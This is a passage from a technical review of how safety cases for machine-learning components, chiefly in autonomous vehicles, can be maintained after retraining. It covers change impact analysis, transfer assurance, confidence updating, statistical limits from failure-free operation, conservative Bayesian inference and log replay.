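The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed retrained their models at intervals from an hour to several months, and none described a scientific method for choosing the interval. One in financial technology said the choice was "finger to the wind". Another, who worked on recommendations, started a new training run as soon as the last one finished, every three or four hours. A third retrained daily because a single daily job was simpler to manage.

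For a recommendation system, retraining too often mainly wastes computing time. In a car, each retraining can also introduce new errors and add to the assessor's work, so waiting may sometimes be safer. Some respondents to Naveed and colleagues retrain automatically when performance falls or the data changes, but someone still has to decide how large a fall or change should trigger retraining. This evidence comes from people who build or run models, so it doesn't show whether safety engineers would choose differently.

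### 2. How large a change is

Developers and safety specialists lack a way to measure how much training data has changed. A function developer told Heyn and colleagues that their team had agreed to collect data in varying weather, but asked what that meant. A functional safety researcher asked whether there was any good measure of variety. Without one, a team can count the images it has added but cannot say how much the new data set differs from the old one.

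The size of a code change is also a poor guide. A manager at an autonomous-vehicle company told Shankar and colleagues about an update in which someone had swapped two variables in the code that prepared extra training data. The model's training accuracy was high, and the team found the mistake only because a colleague happened to read the code closely.

Comparing explanations of the old and new models could be misleading, because two versions could receive different explanations even if they work in much the same way. The experts who spoke to Fresz and colleagues said that some explanation methods give results that nobody can reproduce, and that different methods can disagree about the same decision.

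### 3. Which evidence survives

These studies offer only indirect evidence on this question, which is the central one in assessing an update. A functional safety engineer told Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld that evidence is scattered and that people collect it by hand to build the safety case. A team that works this way would also have to find the outdated evidence by hand after each update.

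The industry researcher who spoke of thousands of updates also described replacing a faulty control computer in a five-year-old vehicle. The new computer's software has to work with the versions running on the vehicle's other computers, so engineers cannot treat it as a separate part. Test evidence for such a vehicle applies to a combination of versions, and changing any one version creates a new combination.

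Carmakers may not know what has changed in a supplier's model. One developer told Heyn and colleagues that a model was a black box to his or her company because the supplier would not reveal the details.

Model developers deal with old evidence more practically. Many of the developers Shankar and colleagues interviewed add failures from real use to their test sets. This improves the tests, but a fair comparison then requires rerunning the old version, because its recorded score came from a different test set. Teams also add hand-written filters to block known errors. One engineer said that removing these filters was too risky even after the model had improved, because it might cause unforeseen failures.

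### 4. What to monitor without ground truth

Once a model is in use, the correct answers against which a team can judge its outputs, called ground truth, often arrive late or never. An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that feedback took at least two weeks, and reported having "no idea" how well the models performed on live data. Another team spent two to three years building a process for labelling live data by hand.

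Until labels arrive, teams look for indirect signs of trouble, such as missing values or inputs outside the usual range. They have to set limits for when these signs raise an alarm, and one engineer said that "no one knows" how to set them. If the limits are too strict, engineers receive so many false alarms that they start to ignore them.

Respondents to Naveed and colleagues' survey also complained about alarm limits and false alarms. Missing labels seemed to trouble them much less. Data quality and availability together made up only 8% of the difficulties they described. However, only about a third of the sample answered the question about difficulties, and many respondents monitor response times and computing load, which can be measured without labels.

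The interviews by Heyn and colleagues suggest that developers and safety managers have different questions about confidence scores. A developer wanted to know what score would be enough to ensure a correct classification. A functional safety manager agreed that confidence was important but asked, "what can actually go wrong here?" The developer was looking for a limit, while the safety manager first wanted to know which failure it should prevent. This compares only one person from each profession, but the same difference exists between a pipeline, which applies limits, and a safety case, which has to explain what failures they prevent.

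### 5. When to stop testing

Six of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed said they lacked requirements for the variety or completeness of their data. One developer asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. The same gap affects test data, because a team cannot know whether it has covered enough conditions without a requirement to check against.

A certification expert gave Fresz and colleagues a more basic reason for the difficulty. Testers of ordinary software assume that some inputs are similar enough for one test to cover the whole group. If a function converts 10 and 20 knots correctly, it will probably convert 15 correctly too. Such groups are hard to identify for a neural network. Testers also assume that a competent programmer's mistakes will not look random, but nobody programmed the network's decisions.

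Safety engineers have no single figure for deciding when to release an update, because more than one kind of failure can hurt people. Model developers outside safety-critical work often have a simple rule. At a company that makes website-building software, an engineer told Shankar and colleagues that a new model could go to everyone once significantly more people subscribed.

An AI researcher interviewed by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld said that society has to decide what is good enough. One of the certification experts suggested asking whether using AI would reduce injuries overall, instead of setting a fixed limit for each system. An update that prevented ten injuries and caused three others would pass the overall test but could fail a limit on the hazard that caused the three.

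### 6. Who signs off

The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed usually approved each stage of a release themselves, sometimes with product managers. Companies with more at stake, such as those making autonomous vehicles, had separate teams to manage evaluation.

All six people in the second round of interviews by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld rejected fully automated development. Their main reason was that courts and companies know how to hold a person responsible but not an AI system. Both professions therefore seem to want a human to approve the release, but it is less clear what that person can vouch for.

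Two experts told Fresz and colleagues that certifiers check whether evidence meets a standard's requirements but have no process for checking whether it is correct. Certifiers assume that the manufacturer has described its product truthfully. With a learned model, an honest manufacturer can still supply wrong evidence, for instance if an explanation method misrepresents how the model works.

AI tools that write safety documents could make this worse. A system safety engineer told Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld that such a tool can produce a complete, well-written hazard analysis whose technical content is wrong. A company with thousands of updates to document has a strong reason to use one, and a certifier who checks only that the required analysis exists would not notice the errors.

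## Which parts of a safety case does a change invalidate?

Engineers already use change impact analysis on conventional systems to work out which requirements, evidence and claims a change may have invalidated. The literature review *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) explains that ISO 26262 and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, both require engineers to analyse the impact of a change and then update the safety case to match.

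The analysis depends on links that engineers recorded when they built the case. A claim links to the evidence that supports it, and the evidence links to whatever it describes, such as a requirement, a data set or a version of the software. After a change, engineers start from the altered item, follow the links and mark everything they reach as suspect. They then decide whether each marked item still holds.

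Suppose the SMIRK team wants to raise the car's top speed from 70 to 90 km/h. SMIRK acts when a collision is less than four seconds away. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 m in that time, which fits the requirement to detect pedestrians within 80 m. At 90 km/h it covers 100 m, so the team has to extend the required range, collect and label images of more distant pedestrians, and test at the new distance. *Assurance Case Maintenance*, from the German research institute fortiss, calls it a "ripple effect" when one change requires others in this way.

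An analysis can err by marking claims that are still true, which wastes work, or by leaving false claims unmarked, which is dangerous. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2021 review found that current analyses tend to mark too much, and that maintenance is mostly manual, costly and prone to error.

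Software can trace some of the links between a system and its safety case. Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2016) represent the system, the safety standard and the safety case as connected models. When the system changes, their method updates part of the safety case and gives an engineer guidelines for completing the rest. They demonstrated it on a car subsystem covered by ISO 26262.

Retraining is harder to analyse than a change in top speed. Established practice is to change a safety-critical system as little as possible and to document each change clearly. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi et al., 2022) points out that machine learning encourages frequent changes and produces no documentation of them that could directly support verification.

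### Noticing that a claim may no longer hold

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) write in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that, under current practice, a team would have to repeat the whole AMLAS process after any retraining. To avoid this, they propose keeping parts of the safety case fixed and reassessing the rest, which they call transfer assurance. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which a developer keeps much of a trained network and retrains only some layers on new data.

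Their process has three stages. In the first, initial development, the team builds the component and its safety case with AMLAS. It then goes through the evidence, assumptions and context in the case, asks what change in the world or the system would invalidate each, and builds monitors to detect those changes. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adult voices needs a monitor that detects other voices.

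In another of their examples, an object classifier has an accuracy of 0.87, and the safety case assumes that the vehicle encounters a certain class of object once every ten hours. If the accuracy figure applies to that class, the classifier gets one wrong about every 77 hours (10 / 0.13). If the vehicle moves to a route where it encounters one every hour, the classifier, with the same accuracy, gets one wrong about every 7.7 hours, so the risk is ten times higher.

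The proposed monitor counts how often the classifier reports the class and triggers a review if the rate changes. It is simple to build but relies on the classifier's own output, so a retrained classifier that misses the class more often could hide a real increase in encounters.

Correct answers are rarely available during operation, so Picardi and colleagues suggest several indirect checks. A moisture sensor can show when fog has probably reduced a road-sign classifier's accuracy. A car's location can cast doubt on a 30 mph sign detected on a British motorway. Frequent emergency stops can reveal a problem before an accident.

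The second stage, change analysis, begins when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model. People assess the effect on the safety case and record their reasoning in a report. They may decide to restrict where the system operates instead of changing the model. If they choose retraining, they should plan it together with the new assurance work and retrain in a way that reduces how much they must recheck. Picardi and colleagues do not expect anyone to automate this assessment, because it depends on human expertise and judgement.

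In the third stage, redevelopment, the team retrains the model, repeats only the necessary parts of AMLAS and updates the monitors. If the team finds a new subclass of object, collects a small set of images and relabels some old ones, it must justify the new images and labels, but it may not need to repeat its work on the historic data or on "frozen" portions of the model.

The paper presents a concept, illustrated with invented examples, and its authors list three open problems:

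- Changes in the environment combine with one another, so it is hard to identify which ones affect a model with complex inputs such as images.
- A team that finds poor performance on a subclass has no guidance on whether to collect data, label subclasses separately or restrict the system's use.
- Nobody yet has a strategy for partly assuring a model that developers train in increments.

The third problem is the most serious, because it leaves open how a team would justify skipping any of the work.

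### Finding the affected claims

A monitor can show that something has changed, but engineers still have to find the claims that depend on it. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) use a database for part of this search. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when a learned vision component detects an obstacle. The vehicle may be safe in one factory but not in another with different corridors or a higher operating speed.

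Their method rewrites evidence and assumptions as measurable quantities or logical formulas that a computer can evaluate. For instance, the original safety case might claim that braking for a non-existent obstacle affects performance but not safety. Cheng and colleagues turn the supporting argument into a formula, which in simpler notation is:

d(t) ≥ B and FP(t) and F(t) → d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T.

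In words, suppose the vehicle behind keeps at least its maximum braking distance, the vision component detects something that isn't there, and the combined sensors also report a nearby object. The front vehicle can then brake without being hit from behind. Engineers give each term semantic tags, which are labels for what it concerns:

| Term | Meaning | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| d | Distance to the vehicle behind | distance, AGV, rear agent |
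| B | Maximum braking distance of the vehicle behind | rear agent, braking distance |
| FP | The vision component reports a non-existent object | false positive, detection |
| F | The combined sensors report a nearby object | fusion, detection |
| T | Maximum time the front vehicle needs to brake | AGV, braking time |

AGV stands for automated guided vehicle, which here is the vehicle with the vision component. If the factory introduces heavier vehicles that take longer to stop, an engineer can search for "braking distance" to find this formula and any other evidence with the same tag. The software can then test whether each formula still holds with the new values.

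If all the evidence remains valid, engineers can update the stored values and close the task. If some evidence is no longer valid, they may be able to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. Some changes require a new argument. For example, replacing an object detector with a component that labels every region of an image requires one because the two make different kinds of error.

The formula also shows how a translation into logic can go wrong. Under the usual rules of logic, an if-then statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. Suppose a heavier vehicle needs 3 m to stop but follows at 2.5 m. The condition d(t) ≥ B is then false, so the formula is true even though the vehicle could hit the one in front. The software would need to check separately that d(t) ≥ B. Cheng and colleagues describe their formula as heavily simplified, so a full version might include that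 check.

Their prototype displays the argument as a tree, highlights invalid evidence in red, and takes results from a testing tool for neural networks. They recommend the method particularly for early prototyping. They report no test of how many affected claims a query misses, though a query can miss a claim because an engineer forgot a tag.

*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof et al., 2022) focuses on whether a team has enough suitable data. Its method starts with a change in the input space, the range of inputs the component is meant to handle. It traces the effects to data sets, performance requirements and other products of the safety work, then recommends how engineers should respond.

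For example, suppose SMIRK's developers want it to work in rain. The change affects the description of the required data, and therefore the training, internal test and verification sets. It also affects the performance requirements, because the limit of 7% missed pedestrians within 50 m would have to hold in rain too. None of SMIRK's 208,884 verification images shows rain, so the existing results support the claim only for clear weather.

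Cârlan and colleagues call their approach semi-automated. They implemented it in FASTEN, a software environment for safety engineering, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving. Their abstract does not report how often the analysis misses an affected claim. The method starts with a change that somebody has described, rather than with the unknown changes in behaviour that retraining can cause.

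### Deciding which evidence to renew

A large safety case may contain more suspect evidence than a team can renew at once. In *Towards systematic maintenance of assurance for evolving self-adaptive systems* (2025), Murphy, Carwehl and colleagues present ReASSURE, a method for managing this work in systems that adjust themselves. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, it identifies the parts of a safety case affected by an update or by persistent alarms during operation. The method prioritises the work using engineers' existing labels, which give the estimated cost of replacing each piece of evidence.

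Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a wider framework that builds on ReASSURE. After a change, engineers would collect the differences between versions, the monitor logs and any incident reports. They would use these to sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then rank the invalid and uncertain ones by how much work they would take to recheck and how important they are to safety. Computers could rerun the checks that take little work, while people handled the difficult or critical ones.

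Most of this is still a plan. So far, the researchers have built a tool for the initial design stage and tried it on a model of a robot that inspects a nuclear storage site. When an engineer saves a changed list of required properties, the tool runs a mathematical checker and produces a new safety argument from the results. Engineers add the cost labels by hand. The researchers leave automated impact analysis and learned components to future work.

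Their robot model also shows a limit of rerunning evidence automatically. It assumes a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move. A complete mission has four moves, so the total chance is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, if nothing else stops the robot. If the robot navigated with a learned component and retraining raised the real chance to 3% per move, the total would rise to about 11.5%. The tool would still calculate 3.9% until someone measured the new rate and changed the model.

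Other tools automate similar work. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes one, with four case studies that include a mail-delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. The tool can update a safety case automatically unless the requirements change. An engineer must then rewrite them in a form the tool can read. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary experience with building and maintaining a safety case through connected software tools.

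### Arguing that the update itself is acceptable

A safety case can also include claims about how the team updates the system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for such claims as part of a larger set for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One branch contains the claim that the system will remain safe as it changes, supported by three others: that the agreed changes are adequate, that the team implements and deploys them correctly, and that the organisation has suitable processes for handling change.

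In the template, Bloomfield and colleagues assume that existing engineering processes are adequate for conventional components, but they consider extra verification almost certainly necessary for learned ones. They expect a team that retrains a model to test whether the new version performs at the same level as the old one.

That test is too weak if performance means average accuracy, which can hide negative flips. A safety team would need to compare the versions for each hazard and each important group of people.

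The templates also make room for doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term defeater for a reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Engineers write defeaters into the safety case and try to answer them. Three of the listed defeaters apply directly to retraining:

| Doubt | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Engineers may struggle to trace a change in a learned component to requirements | Do more testing, including regression tests |
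| They may not know which test cases suit the modified component | Use impact analysis to choose tests, and run additional ones |
| They may have no practical way to control changes to the component | Release the new version on a limited scale first |

These responses may not remove the doubt. In one example diagram, a defeater about a changed learned component remains because the new verification evidence may not be enough to answer it, so an assessor can see what the team has failed to establish. Under the same guidance, teams should also consider the risk of not updating, because leaving a known critical flaw may be more dangerous than fixing it.

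Adelard discussed potential defeaters with defence and outside experts at two workshops. The guidance on change contains no worked example of a retrained model, so it does not show whether a team following it would find the claims that retraining had invalidated.

### Updating confidence

The methods described so far mostly treat evidence as valid or invalid, but confidence in a claim can also rise or fall gradually. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate such changes from data that a system collects in use. Subjective logic is a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. If there are r observations for the claim and s against it, then

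b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2) and u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The 2 is a standard setting that keeps uncertainty high while there are few observations. In Herd and colleagues' example, a learned component must detect traffic cones at road works. During development it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then increase the uncertainty because the test data may have faults that these counts do not reflect.

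While the system is in use, a monitor examines the camera images in groups of ten. An image counts against the claim if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Simply adding the new observations to the old ones would barely change belief in the claim. Starting from the figures without the extra uncertainty, if two of the ten images counted against the claim, belief would fall only from 0.9558 to 0.9551.

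Herd and colleagues consider this response too slow for safety. Their rule first combines the old and new observations, then moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of failure in the latest group. Confidence therefore drops quickly after failures and recovers slowly when they stop. The rule deliberately departs from ordinary probability, so its result should not be read as the probability that the claim is true.

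They tested the rule in a driving simulator, where the software has the position of every cone, information that a real car lacks. The method also needs well-chosen alarm limits and assumes that successive groups of images are independent, but a detector that fails on one group may well fail on the next for the same reason.

The experiment follows a single detector over time. If a team retrained it, the 2,334 successful detections would be evidence about the old version. Herd and colleagues mention major software releases as a time to update some safety indicators, and they suggest raising uncertainty as evidence gets older. They give no rule for how much confidence in the old model should carry over to a new one.

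*Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* describes Certus, a language for calculating belief in a complete safety argument. Its calculations can account for whether a piece of evidence is available, so engineers could use it to see how withdrawing old test results affects belief in the main claim. They would still have to decide which results to withdraw.

### Behaviour with no recorded dependency

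All the methods that trace a change depend on someone having recorded the right links. Tracing works for SMIRK's top speed because physics connects speed to distance. No similar rule connects new images of children to the particular claims that retraining will affect. Picardi and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to predict the effect of even a small change in the data.

A team can link every performance claim to the model's weights. It must then recheck all those claims after each retraining, which is safe but leaves much of the work that transfer assurance is supposed to avoid. The team can instead use narrower links, such as one between images of children and claims about detecting children. This leaves fewer claims to recheck, but retraining may also have invalidated others, because it can alter the model's output for almost any input.

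Tracing still helps with parts of the case that do not depend on the weights. If the SMIRK team added images of children and retrained the detector, it could sort parts of its evidence as follows:

| Part of the case | Depends on the weights? | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a pedestrian can be fatal | No | Keep |
| Labels on existing images are accurate | No | Keep |
| Training data is balanced | No, but it depends on the data set | Check again |
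| Confidence threshold is 0.448 | Yes | Set again |
| Miss rate within 50 m is below 7% | Yes | Measure again |
| Miss rate for road workers is acceptable | Yes | Add this claim and test it |

Tracing cannot solve the problem in the last row. SMIRK's safety case had no separate requirement for the road worker who accounted for most of the anomaly detector's extra misses, so an analysis that follows links between existing claims would find no claim to mark.

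The results reported for these methods show that software can find recorded dependencies, rerun checks or recalculate confidence. They do not include the test that matters most for retraining, which is to retrain a model, use an analysis to choose which claims to leave alone, and then check whether those claims are still true. SMIRK's code and images are public, so researchers could run this test by retraining its detector many times and comparing the analysis's choices with a full set of new test results each time. The most important result would be the number of claims that the analysis left alone but the new tests showed to be false.

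### Freezing layers and rerunning tests

Transfer assurance offers one way to limit rechecking, by freezing part of the network. A frozen layer at the start of the network keeps its weights and still produces the same output for the same image, so evidence about that layer alone can survive. But the final output also depends on the retrained layers, so it can change even for images that the update was not meant to affect.

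The invented two-weight detector from earlier, which reports a pedestrian at a score of 0.5 or more, shows why. This time the developer freezes the weight for uprightness at 0.4 and raises only the weight for size, from 0.4 to 0.5:

| Object | Upright | Size | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Bollard | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Hedge | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

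The detector now finds the child and ignores the bollard, which it had reported as a pedestrian when both weights changed. But it also reports the hedge as a pedestrian. Freezing prevented one error but not all errors, so the team would still have to test the whole detector. Picardi and colleagues say only that new work on frozen portions "may be unnecessary", and they give no method for proving it.

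Rerunning the tests is a better answer because nobody has to predict which results have changed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a safety argument may have gaps, and suggest repeating some or all of the tests after an impact analysis. A team could rerun SMIRK's verification images and 38 simulated scenarios after every retraining, and limit impact analysis to work that people have to do by hand.

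Some evidence, such as an independent review or a test with a real vehicle, is difficult to repeat automatically. Even a complete rerun would not reveal the road-worker problem if the only requirement were an average miss rate below 7%.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts between the parts of a system. A contract states the conditions a component needs and what its output should satisfy under those conditions. If a new version still meets its contract, the team may have to reassess only that component. However, SMIRK's contract would have to include limits for road workers and other groups, and the team would have to test the new detector against each limit.

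Zheng and colleagues present this kind of partial reassessment as a research goal. So does *Software-Defined Defence*, a fortiss white paper by Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026). It recommends that researchers and industry demonstrate incremental certification for military software between 2027 and 2029.

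## How much of the old version's test record counts for the new one?

A developer can rerun stored tests on every new version but can't rerun the old version's hours in use, which are valuable evidence because they include situations nobody thought to test. If a fleet of driverless cars runs for a year without a serious failure and the developer then retrains the software, someone has to decide how much that year still counts as evidence. A useful first step is to work out how much a clean record can show about a system that never changes.

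### The 3/n limit

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour, because at any higher rate at least one failure would have occurred more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the limit is 3 failures per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the record cannot show that. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

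In the best-known use of this limit, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their report, *Driving to Safety*, was published by the American research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

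| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows for failures during the test and gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements take much longer to confirm. If the cars caused 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, the test would take 215 billion miles.

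Comparing two versions of a system is even harder, because the developer has to estimate the old version's death rate from its own limited record, whereas Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known. By the same arithmetic, showing that a new version causes 20% fewer deaths than an old one that matches the human rate would take about 25 billion miles with each version.

### A new version every six weeks

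All these figures assume that the software stays the same throughout the test. Suppose instead that a fleet drives 5,000 hours a day in total and receives a new version every 42 days, so each version gathers 210,000 hours. If a version's record starts from zero and it has no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate after 42 days is 3 / 210,000, or about 1.4 failures per 100,000 hours.

| Fleet hours per day | Days between versions | Hours per version | Limit per 100,000 hours |
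|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14 | 70,000 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 210,000 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 180 | 900,000 | 0.33 |
| 20,000 | 42 | 840,000 | 0.36 |
| 50,000 | 42 | 2,100,000 | 0.14 |

At 25 miles an hour, the death rate for human driving is about 0.027 per 100,000 hours. The lowest rate the fleet can demonstrate with one version in 42 days is about 52 times higher. To show that it matches the human rate, the fleet would have to be 52 times larger or keep one version for six years. The human rate of reported injuries is about 1.9 per 100,000 hours, so 42 days with one version could just support a claim to match that rate, provided that nobody was hurt in that time.

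The limit also comes too late to inform the release decision. It is 60 per 100,000 hours after one day and falls to 1.4 only on the day the next version replaces the one it describes.

Adding the records of successive versions together gives a limit only on their average failure rate. Ten versions with no failures give 2.1 million hours and a limit of 0.14 failures per 100,000 hours. The average would still be 0.14 if the first nine versions never failed and the tenth failed at a rate of 1.4 per 100,000 hours. Without some assumption about how the versions are related, the nine older records provide no evidence about the newest version.

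IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021). They consider this too strict because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant. However, it is hard to say how relevant the old record is.

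The earlier claim was about software in general, and the random-seed experiments on neural networks support it only in part. Average accuracy barely changed after retraining, so the old version's average is a fair estimate of the new one's. But the retrained networks failed on different cases, so the old record is a poor guide to how the new version will handle any particular hazard.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

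Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every failure rate the system might have. Each test the system passes then shifts probability from high rates to low ones. If x is the probability that the system fails each time it has to act, passing n tests multiplies the prior probability of x by (1 − x)ⁿ, and the assessor rescales the results to add up to 1.

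The weakness of this method is the prior. Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and most of the confidence in the final answer may come from a prior chosen for convenience. In conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those that fit these beliefs.

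Salako and colleagues apply it to a self-driving car. The developer is 90% confident that the car causes no more than one fatal accident in 10 billion miles, and wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100 million, roughly the human rate. The worst prior puts the other 10% of belief on a rate just above one in 100 million. At that rate the developer's claim would be false, but the car could still complete a long test without a fatal accident.

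The developer therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1, so a clean run has to be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely for the good car as for the bad one. A clean run reaches that ratio after 75.5 million miles, compared with the 300 million that 3/n would require. The developer's initial 90% confidence in effect replaces the other 225 million miles. That is a strong assumption, because the developer has to be nearly sure, before any test, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver.

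### The "thought-to-be-better" trap

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that using the old version's reliability as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. This prior seems cautious when assessors know a lot about the old version and believe the new one is better.

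In an invented example, an assessor thinks the old version of a braking system is equally likely to be good, failing 1 in every 10,000 times it has to act, or poor, failing 1 in every 100. The update leaves a good system unchanged and improves a poor one to 1 failure in 500, so the new version is never worse than the old one. The new version then passes 500 tests.

| | Old version's prior reused | True prior for the new version |
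|---|---|---|
| Failure probability in the good case | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failure probability in the poor case | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected failures per 10,000 demands, before the tests | 50.5 | 10.5 |
| Chance of passing 500 tests in the poor case | 0.7% | 36.8% |
| Probability of the poor case after passing | 0.7% | 27.9% |
| Expected failures per 10,000 demands, after the tests | 1.7 | 6.3 |

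The old prior was pessimistic before the tests, as the assessor intended, but after them it gives a failure rate almost four times too low. Passing the tests nearly rules out a system that fails once in 100 demands, because it would almost certainly have failed during them, but a system that fails once in 500 demands passes quite often. The update lowered the failure rate in the poor case, which also made that case harder to detect by testing.

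Littlewood and colleagues calculated the worst case for a more realistic spread of beliefs. In one of their examples, the old system fails on about 1 demand in 1,000 on average, and the new one is certainly no worse and passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who reused the old system's prior would expect 0.9 failures per 100,000 demands. The conservative method guarantees only that the expected number is at most 2.6.

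Assessors are rarely certain that a new system is an improvement, and a little doubt makes a large difference. If the assessor in the same example is only 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the guaranteed figure rises to 11.4 failures per 100,000 demands, and it cannot fall below 8.6 however many tests the system passes. With that much doubt, using the old record can increase the number of tests needed. In a similar case, Littlewood and colleagues found that the conservative method needed 100,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that ordinary statistics would support, at 99% confidence, after about 40,000.

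Doubt about whether the new system is at least as good as the old one matters less if the old one might have no faults. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the guaranteed failure rate for the new system is still 1 in 1,000. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, the guaranteed rate falls to about 1 in 27,000.

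Such a belief may be reasonable for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, which Salako and colleagues consider simple enough that it might be perfect. It can't be held about a typical learned detector such as SMIRK's, which is already known to miss some pedestrians.

### Confidence that an update is no worse

The value of the old version's test record depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that the update did no harm. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified this confidence. They suggested that a number could come from the past success of bug fixes, formal analysis of both versions, or a design that adds an extra safety check to the old system and leaves the rest unchanged.

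The argument for counting the old version's test record is strongest when the new version keeps all the old protections and adds another, because it should then fail less often. This argument does not apply to retraining, which does not guarantee that any of the old behaviour will remain. Even adding a detector that can trigger the brakes may reduce missed pedestrians but increase ghost braking.

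For a retrained model, a team would probably have to rely on its history of updates. Suppose 20 earlier updates all left the system no worse, and the next update is of the same kind. The reasoning behind 3/n then gives a 95% upper limit of 14% on the proportion of harmful updates. To reduce this to 1%, the team would need 299 harmless updates in a row, which would take 34 years at one every 42 days. It would also have to know that each update was harmless, but a single version's record is too short to show that for rare failures.

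A longer record for the old version does not always increase confidence in the new one. Salako and colleagues analysed a self-driving car moving from one city to another, and their mathematics applies equally to a change of version. At first, failure-free miles in the first city reduced the number needed in the second. But in the cases where they calculated the turning point, further failure-free miles beyond roughly 500 million lowered confidence in the car in the second city.

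This happens because the developer's 95% confidence that the car is no less safe in the second city leaves a 5% chance that it is less safe, possibly by a lot. The better the car performs in the first city, the harder that performance is to match in the second. A developer could avoid the problem with evidence that limits how much less safe the car can be in the second city. For an update, this would mean evidence that limits how much damage retraining can do.

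Engineers have made this mistake with unchanged software too. The developers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit that had worked well on Ariane 4, and the rocket was destroyed on its first flight in 1996. Littlewood and colleagues cite it as a case in which people wrongly believed that the new conditions were no more demanding than the old.

### Replaying logged data

The old version's results may not apply to the new one, but the situations it encountered are still useful for testing. In log replay, a team feeds the recorded camera images and other sensor data to both versions and compares their outputs. Both receive the same inputs, so neither can do better because of easier driving conditions.

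Testing both versions on the same scenes makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose a team replays a million recorded scenes with a pedestrian in each, and the old detector misses 100 while the new one misses 120. If these results came from two separate sets of a million scenes, the difference of 20 could easily be chance. But if both versions saw the same scenes and 90 of the misses are shared, the new detector fails on 30 scenes that the old one handled (negative flips) and succeeds on 10 that the old one missed. McNemar's test then gives (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10, which is clearly significant. The team can also examine the 30 negative flips for a common cause.

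Replay can also reduce the work of labelling. A log from an uneventful year does not record which detections were correct, and nobody can check a million scenes by hand. People can instead check only the scenes on which the versions disagree. This shows which version is better on the log, but it does not reveal failures that both versions share.

Replay works best for a component that only observes, such as a detector. It is less reliable for a whole vehicle, because the recorded traffic does not react to the new version. Suppose the old version braked gently for a cyclist and the driver behind slowed gently in response. If the new version brakes hard, the recorded car will still slow gently, and the replay may show a collision that a real driver would have avoided. If the new version pulls out in front of another car, the replay cannot show whether that driver would have given way.

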